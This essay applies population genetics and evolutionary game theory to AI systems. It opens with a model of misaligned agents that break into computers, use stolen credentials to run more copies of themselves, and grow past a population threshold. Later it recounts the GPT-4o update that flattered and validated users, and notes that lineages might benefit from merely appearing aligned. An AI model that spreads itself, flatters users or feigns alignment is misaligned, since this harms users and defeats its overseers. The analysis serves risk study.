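For some questions, the number of running agents matters directly. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models misaligned agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. It counts active systems that can help add others, so a controller and its subagents count as one if they act together.

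Suppose first that the agents work alone. In each period, an agent's attempt succeeds with probability *q* and then adds κ agents on average, while a fraction μ of all agents disappears, for example because someone detects them. If a period lasts τ, the population changes according to

$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt} = N(\kappa q-\mu)$$

It grows if *q* is above μ/κ, regardless of N. If the agents collaborate on one joint attempt instead, the probability of success, *p*(N), rises with their number. Crawley and Tanaka assume that

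$$p(N) = 1-(1-p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability of success that someone has measured in a group of $N_{\text{ref}}$ agents, and β measures how much larger groups help. The population grows only if *p*(N) exceeds $p_{\text{crit}}$ = μ/κ, which happens above a size $N_{\text{crit}}$ that satisfies

$$\left(\frac{N_{\text{crit}}}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta} = \frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{crit}}}$$

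In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires 20%, and β is 0.035. A test with 16 agents would show the population shrinking, but a population of more than about 463 would grow. Ecologists call this a *strong Allee effect*, after Warder Allee, who found that goldfish survived longer in groups. The agents could all run the same model, so a population could cross the threshold without adding a lineage or making any agent more capable.

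The result relies on several assumptions:

- The mixture of models, tools and budgets stays the same as the population grows.
- A successful attempt adds agents in proportion to the current population, as if one discovery allowed every agent to start new ones.
- Larger populations lose the same fraction of their agents, although they might be easier to detect.
- Computers and stolen credentials never run short.
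- Agents divide the work and share discoveries, so useful work rises in proportion to their number.

Crawley and Tanaka also tried other assumptions about useful work, with the remaining values unchanged.

| How useful work changes as agents are added | Population sizes that grow |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | Above 463 |
| Rises more slowly, as N to the power 0.72 | Above 1,714 |
| Levels off because of a bottleneck in communication | Above 550 |
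| Eventually falls because of congestion | Between 761 and 2,610 |

The threshold is very sensitive to the inputs. If better defences raised the required probability of success from 20% to 30%, the threshold would rise from 463 to about 21,000. Crawley and Tanaka estimated β from published results for one, four and sixteen agents on a test of software attacks, and got values between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. In their example, those values would put the threshold between about 90 and 1,800. They treat the estimates only as a consistency check, because many curves can fit three points and the test did not involve adding agents.

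The growth equation also leaves out luck, which may matter even in a large population. All the agents share one attempt, so they succeed or fail together in each period, however many there are. If a success doubles the number of agents and a fifth of the existing agents disappear every period, the average size stays constant at 463 agents, but a few runs with many successes hold that average up. A typical population shrinks by about 6% per period, for the same reason that shared shocks lower a lineage's long-run growth. A typical population would need a 27.5% chance of success to grow, which requires about 7,800 agents. If the gains and losses were both a tenth as large, about 600 agents would be enough.

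Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any current population is near such a threshold. They propose that developers gradually increase the number of agents in controlled environments, measure how the success rate changes, and repeat the tests for each new generation of models. In the public results they found for security tasks, the largest group had 16 agents, while OpenAI ran about 10,000 on a mathematical problem.

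## Where finite-population models are also strained

The Moran process and the Wright–Fisher model include chance, which the replicator equation leaves out. But biologists built both for populations in which nobody plans anything. Individuals get their type from a randomly chosen parent, keep it for life and meet everyone except themselves. AI developers break all of these assumptions. Choosing a different N sometimes fixes the problem, but other cases need a different kind of model. Changes in population size and very large families also break the standard assumptions, but the corrections for those are better understood.

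### Updates that replace every copy at once

The Moran process has one birth and one death per step. *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* notes that this assumes the population's ecology has already settled down. Even in the Wright–Fisher model, each new member's parent is drawn independently, whereas a developer who updates a model changes all the copies with a single decision.

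OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. On Thursday 24 April 2025, the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

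The Moran process can account for the speed of the change. If sessions are the individuals, each lasts an hour, and the new version leaves two copies for every one the old version leaves, the new version could spread from one session to practically all of a million in about 41 generations, or less than two days. But it would have only a 50% chance of taking over, because it could easily die out while rare. OpenAI's rollout ran no such risk because it followed from one decision.

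The rollback is harder to fit into these models. A type that has vanished from a Moran population can't return without a new mutation, but OpenAI could bring back the old version because it had kept the weights. A plant population whose old types survive as buried seeds would be a closer match.

The best repair is to count stored versions instead of sessions, as the tests for a unit already suggest for traits in the weights. A release is then a single event, like the jackpots in Eldon and Wakeley's model, that replaces a fraction of all running instances equal to the developer's share of use. Counting sessions would give hundreds of millions of births and deaths for that week and would make drift seem negligible, even though there were only two decisions about the weights and one about the prompt.

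### When deliberate choices act like drift

In both standard models, chance determines which individuals leave copies, whereas developers and their customers choose which AI systems are copied. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) point out in *The Cooperation Ceiling* that the Moran process has no decision step, since an individual can't refuse the type it receives. That assumption fits offspring, which don't choose their parents, much better than it fits companies choosing an AI system.

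A deliberate choice can have the same effect as chance on a trait that the chooser ignores. Suppose five models have equal shares and two of them flatter their users. Customers then choose by coding skill alone, and the shares change to 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. If flattery is unrelated to coding skill, any two of the five are equally likely to be the flatterers. The flatterers' expected combined share is still 40%, but its standard deviation is about 16 percentage points. A Wright–Fisher population of between nine and ten would vary as much in one generation, and the formula for variance effective size gives 9.4.

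This defence requires the choice to be unrelated to the trait, and a choice can favour a trait even when nobody is thinking about it. The GPT-4o update fails this condition. OpenAI's hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and none of the tests it used to decide a launch measured it. But the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI then launched the update because the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Flattery probably helped the update get chosen, which is selection even though nobody set out to choose a flattering model. Withdrawing the update because of the flattery was selection in the opposite direction.

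Similar selection can act on traits that people try to judge. Lo and Zhao argue that if humans restrict AI systems they judge to be self-directed, but judge imperfectly, lineages may benefit from merely appearing aligned.

Chance in testing can affect which version of a system a developer launches. Suppose 51% of all users would prefer the better of two versions, and the developer launches whichever wins a majority in a trial. The worse version can still win if the users in the trial happen to favor it.

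| Users in the trial | Chance that the developer launches the better version |
|---|---|
| 100 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

The number of copies run after launch does not affect these odds. For a trait that only slightly affects users' preferences, the size of the trial therefore limits how well selection works, much as population size does in the standard models. Sampling error probably does not explain the GPT-4o launch, though. If users do like flattery at first, a larger trial would only have made the company more confident.

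Cattle breeding is the best precedent for treating choices as drift. Breeders choose bulls deliberately, mostly for their daughters' milk, and geneticists still use effective population size to predict what happens to the rest of the genome. This is justified because a bull carries two copies of each gene and each calf receives one at random, so chance remains after the breeder has chosen. Recombination also separates most genes from the ones that affect milk. AI researchers lack this justification because copying a model's weights involves no such randomness. Once we know which model customers chose and what traits it has, nothing random is left, and "drift" describes only how uncertain we were beforehand.

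Comparing many traits can reduce that uncertainty, because the same few decisions change the shares of hundreds of traits at once. If the decisions were unrelated to those traits, the changes should scatter around zero by about the amount that Ne predicts. If traits that please users rise repeatedly, something other than drift is responsible. A single trait at a single developer isn't enough to distinguish drift from other causes.

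### Variation with a direction

Standard finite-population models assume undirected mutation and fixed inheritance. But engineers change AI models for a purpose, and further training can change an AI model in ways that its descendants inherit.

Lo and Zhao estimate in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* how much difference this makes. In their model, the environment is in one of two states each generation, and each state rewards a different action. If one state occurs with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a share *p* of its members takes the action that succeeds in that state. A lineage in which the share is *f* instead loses growth of

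$$R_p(f) = p\ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

per generation. At the start, *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new ideal way, and the rest still behave in the old one.

Lo and Zhao then compare three ways of adapting. In *Darwinian* evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage, and the population adapts only as the rare lineage takes over. In *Lamarckian* evolution, the other lineage also learns, closing 10% of the remaining gap each generation and passing on the improvement. In *agent-directed* evolution, that other lineage first generates variants of itself, each closing a random fraction of the gap up to one half, and keeps the best variant for further learning. The table gives the average number of generations until the loss of growth falls to a given fraction of its original size.

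| Remaining loss | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant | Agent-directed, ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Most of the Darwinian delay comes from waiting for a rare lineage to become common. Without the model's assumption that individual luck averages out, the contrast with learning would be greater, because learning doesn't depend on a single individual's survival. In a population of 10,000, the adapted lineage would consist of one individual, which has a 48% chance of picking the wrong action and leaving no offspring in the first generation.

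With these numbers, the long-run ranking holds only if learning closes at least 7.8% of the gap per generation. Slower learning weakens selection between the two lineages by making them more alike, and it doesn't quite make up for that weakening. Still, if learning closed only 5% of the gap per generation, the loss would fall to 1% after about 46 generations, far sooner than by selection alone. The condition matters more for the last stages of adaptation than for the first.

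These numbers come from chosen parameters, not measurements of AI systems, and the model assumes every variant moves in the right direction. Lo and Zhao relax this assumption by giving the search a wrong target. More variants then bring the lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection can still correct the population because the lineage with the right behaviour grows faster. But the correction is slow if the target is only slightly wrong. With a target of 0.55 instead of 0.60, the misdirected lineage loses about 0.5% of its growth per generation. A better lineage starting at one in 10,000 would need about 1,800 generations to reach half of the population, which is 450 years if a generation lasts three months. OpenAI's rating signal was arguably a wrong target of this kind, and people corrected it within days by looking at what the model did.

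A modest repair is to treat learning as mutation biased in one direction. If each release has a 30% chance of removing a habit and no chance of restoring it, the expected share of models with the habit falls by 30% per generation, whatever Ne is. Drift then affects only how much the actual share differs from the expected share. This approach requires measuring the removal rate, which would change whenever the developer's priorities changed.

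OpenAI's account also describes a form of recombination that copying weights does not capture. The company tests many small changes to its training process separately, then combines them in one updated model. This lets improvements come together without competing, but their effects don't simply add up. Each change in the April update had looked beneficial alone, and the company's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy.

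### Games in which nobody meets itself

Game-theoretic versions of the Moran process usually assume that individuals play against everyone except themselves. If type A earns *a* against its own type and *b* against type B, and there are *i* individuals of type A, each of them earns on average

$$\pi_A = \frac{a(i-1) + b(N-i)}{N-1}$$

The −1 in the numerator hardly matters among thousands of individuals, but among three it removes one of the three possible partners, always one of the individual's own type.

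One consequence is that harming others can pay. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, showed that stable strategies in finite populations are "spiteful", in that they lower competitors' payoffs as well as raising the player's own, and that this tendency grows as the population shrinks. Heydon (2023), in *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*, explains the effect with a model by Patrick Forber and Rory Smead. Anyone who meets a prosocial individual earns *b*, and anyone who meets a spiteful one earns only 1. Being spiteful costs *c*. Selection favours spite if

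$$b > c(N-1) + 1$$

With a cost of 0.1, the benefit must exceed 10.9 for selection to favour spite in a population of 100, but only 1.2 in a population of three. Spiteful individuals gain because they can meet every prosocial individual, while a prosocial individual can meet all of them except itself. If individuals can also meet themselves, this advantage disappears and selection never favours spite. Spite may still evolve by chance, because a fixed cost matters less as the benefit grows. In Forber and Smead's simulations, its chance of evolving approached one half.

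Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argue that harming random competitors is selfish rather than spiteful. The harm reduces competition for everyone left, including the individual who caused it, and that individual's share of the benefit is larger in a small population. True spite lowers the actor's own reproduction, and it can evolve only if individuals direct the harm at those less related to them. The models predict the same behaviour whichever term is used, but AI agents that could recognise copies of themselves might be able to direct harm in this way.

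Copies of the same lineage often meet each other, so the usual exclusion of self-interaction is a poor assumption when lineages are the players. The table compares three assumptions about who meets whom, using a prisoner's dilemma between three lineages of equal size in which all instances of a lineage behave alike. Two cooperators earn 3 each, and two defectors earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The last column comes from a Moran process with three individuals, in which payoffs determine the rate of copying.

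| Who meets whom | Payoffs with one defector (cooperator, defector) | Payoffs with two defectors (cooperator, defector) | Chance that a single cooperator takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only other lineages | 1.5, 5.0 | 0, 3.0 | 0% |
| Any instance, at random | 2.0, 3.7 | 1.0, 2.3 | 13% |
| Own lineage 80% of the time | 2.7, 1.8 | 2.4, 1.4 | 51% |

A lineage with no advantage would have a 33% chance. Random meetings with copies of the same lineage thus make defection less profitable without reversing the result. Cooperators do better only if instances meet their own lineage more than about 64% of the time, as they might if most work happens within single-company teams. Even then, the result holds only for a disposition in the weights, because two copies that work for rival users may have instructions to compete.

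The exclusion can also change which type is more common in the long run. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, proved for a wide range of copying rules that, if mutation is equally likely in both directions, A is more common than B when

$$a(N-2) + bN > cN + d(N-2)$$

where *c* and *d* are now B's payoffs against A and against its own type. With payoffs of 10 and 3 for A, and 11 and 1 for B, A is more common in populations of 19 or more and B in populations of 17 or fewer. If self-meetings are possible, the condition becomes *a* + *b* > *c* + *d*, population size drops out, and A is more common at every size.

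In the extreme case, a population of two, a newcomer and a resident meet only each other, so how a type treats its own kind has no effect on which one takes over. This helps explain why *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports results for two individuals separately from those for all other sizes. It also means that self-recognition, which emerged among strategies in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017), could not help there.

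### Too few individuals for the usual approximations

Many standard formulas come from the *diffusion approximation*, which replaces the number of individuals with a continuous share and treats chance as many tiny random changes in that share. They work best when N is large and advantages are small. With five individuals, only large advantages matter, and those are the cases where the formulas are least accurate. If a single newcomer among five leaves twice as many copies as each of its rivals, its exact chance of taking over in a Moran process is 52%. The approximation for small advantages, with Ne set to half the headcount, gives 64%.

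Rules of thumb can also give the wrong answer in very small populations. According to the *one-third rule*, which Traulsen and Hauert explain, weak selection favours a newcomer in a coordination game if the share above which its type does better than the other is less than one third. Suppose type A earns 1.5 against itself and 0.9 against B, while B earns 1.0 against A and 1.1 against itself. A does better once its share exceeds 29%, so by this rule selection favours it in a large population. But in a population of three, A's chance of taking over is 31.9%, slightly less than the 33.3% of a neutral type.

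Finite-population models have difficulties even when populations are large. Zhou and Qian (2011), in *Fixation, transient landscape and diffusion's dilemma in stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, studied coordination games, where a population stays near one convention for a very long time before a rare series of chance events moves it to the other. The usual diffusion approximation correctly describes the small fluctuations around each convention, but it can misjudge which convention the population favours in the long run. An alternative approximation predicts the long run correctly but fails in the short run. Coalescent theory is also strained when populations are small, because several lines of descent often merge at once.

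Both standard models also measure time in generations, but the intervals between AI releases can be irregular. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or one every two or three months, yet the April version lasted only a few days. If release cycles vary for reasons unrelated to the trait, one can count decisions instead of years. If release cycles differ between types, comparing success per generation can give the wrong winner. For example, a lineage that grows by 20% with each quarterly release doubles in a year and overtakes one that grows by 50% with each annual release.

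### Models that suit a few developers

A population of only a handful of individuals can be modelled exactly, without approximations. One can list every possible state of the population, work out the probability of moving between each pair of states, and solve the resulting *Markov chain*. The chances of takeover in the table of three lineages came from a chain with four states, for zero, one, two or three cooperators.

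Such a chain needs more states if the individuals differ. In Foster and colleagues' framework, each player can have its own payoffs, so the state must record which players cooperate, not only how many. With two options each, three players give eight states, ten give 1,024, and twenty give about a million. This is manageable if the players are AI developers, because there are few of them, but not if they are the developers' customers.

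Foster and colleagues also replace the copying rule. In the Moran process and in imitation rules like the Fermi comparison, players look at how well others are doing, so a small company may copy a policy that works only for a large one. Under *introspection dynamics*, a player instead compares its current payoff with what it would earn after changing strategy. Under *aspiration dynamics*, it compares its payoff with a target. Foster and colleagues proved that rules based only on others' success cap the probability of cooperation in the social dilemmas they studied, and that introspection and aspiration dynamics can exceed that cap.

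In the same prisoner's dilemma, suppose one lineage has 60% of all instances, instances meet at random, and all the other lineages defect. The large lineage earns 1.8 if it cooperates and 1.0 if it defects, because its instances mostly meet each other. Its developer therefore has a reason to cooperate. But the defectors earn 3.4 when it cooperates, so a Moran process would favour them. In this game, any lineage with more than half of the instances earns more by cooperating, whatever the others do. Its developer might still defect if it cares more about its rank among competitors than about its own earnings, which would be spite in Schaffer's sense.

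An explicit model of strategic firms goes further by giving each developer its own goals, costs and information. It can also include a regulator, a contract or a developer's expectation that a rival will respond. For cases where randomness isn't needed, *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009) offers an intermediate step, a variant of the Moran process that becomes completely deterministic when selection is strong, even in a small population. This variant may suit a market where customers always buy the best model, but it still assumes that success alone determines what spreads.

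Agent-based simulation is more useful when many people make decisions. Willis and colleagues could give 512 simulated users thousands of strategies written by three language models, which would be infeasible with an exact chain. They describe their results as a guide to where the population tends to go, not how long it takes to get there. The outcome also depends on which strategies the modeller includes. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* warns that, under weak selection, strategies that are always worse than another can still strongly affect the results of finite-population models, although one can safely leave them out in classical game theory.

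| Model | Where it fits best | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Markov chain | A few developers whose choices have known probabilities | The number of states multiplies with each player |
| Explicit model of firms | Developers with known goals who anticipate each other | Goals are often secret, and several outcomes may be stable |
| Agent-based simulation | Many users who copy, compare and switch | Results depend on the copying rule and many other settings |

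Modelling the GPT-4o update would require a combination of these. A simulation could represent how users rate flattering answers, but a model of one firm would have to represent the decision to launch, including how much weight the company gave its expert testers. OpenAI has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when trials with users look good. A Moran process could represent that change of policy only as a different fitness for the same model.
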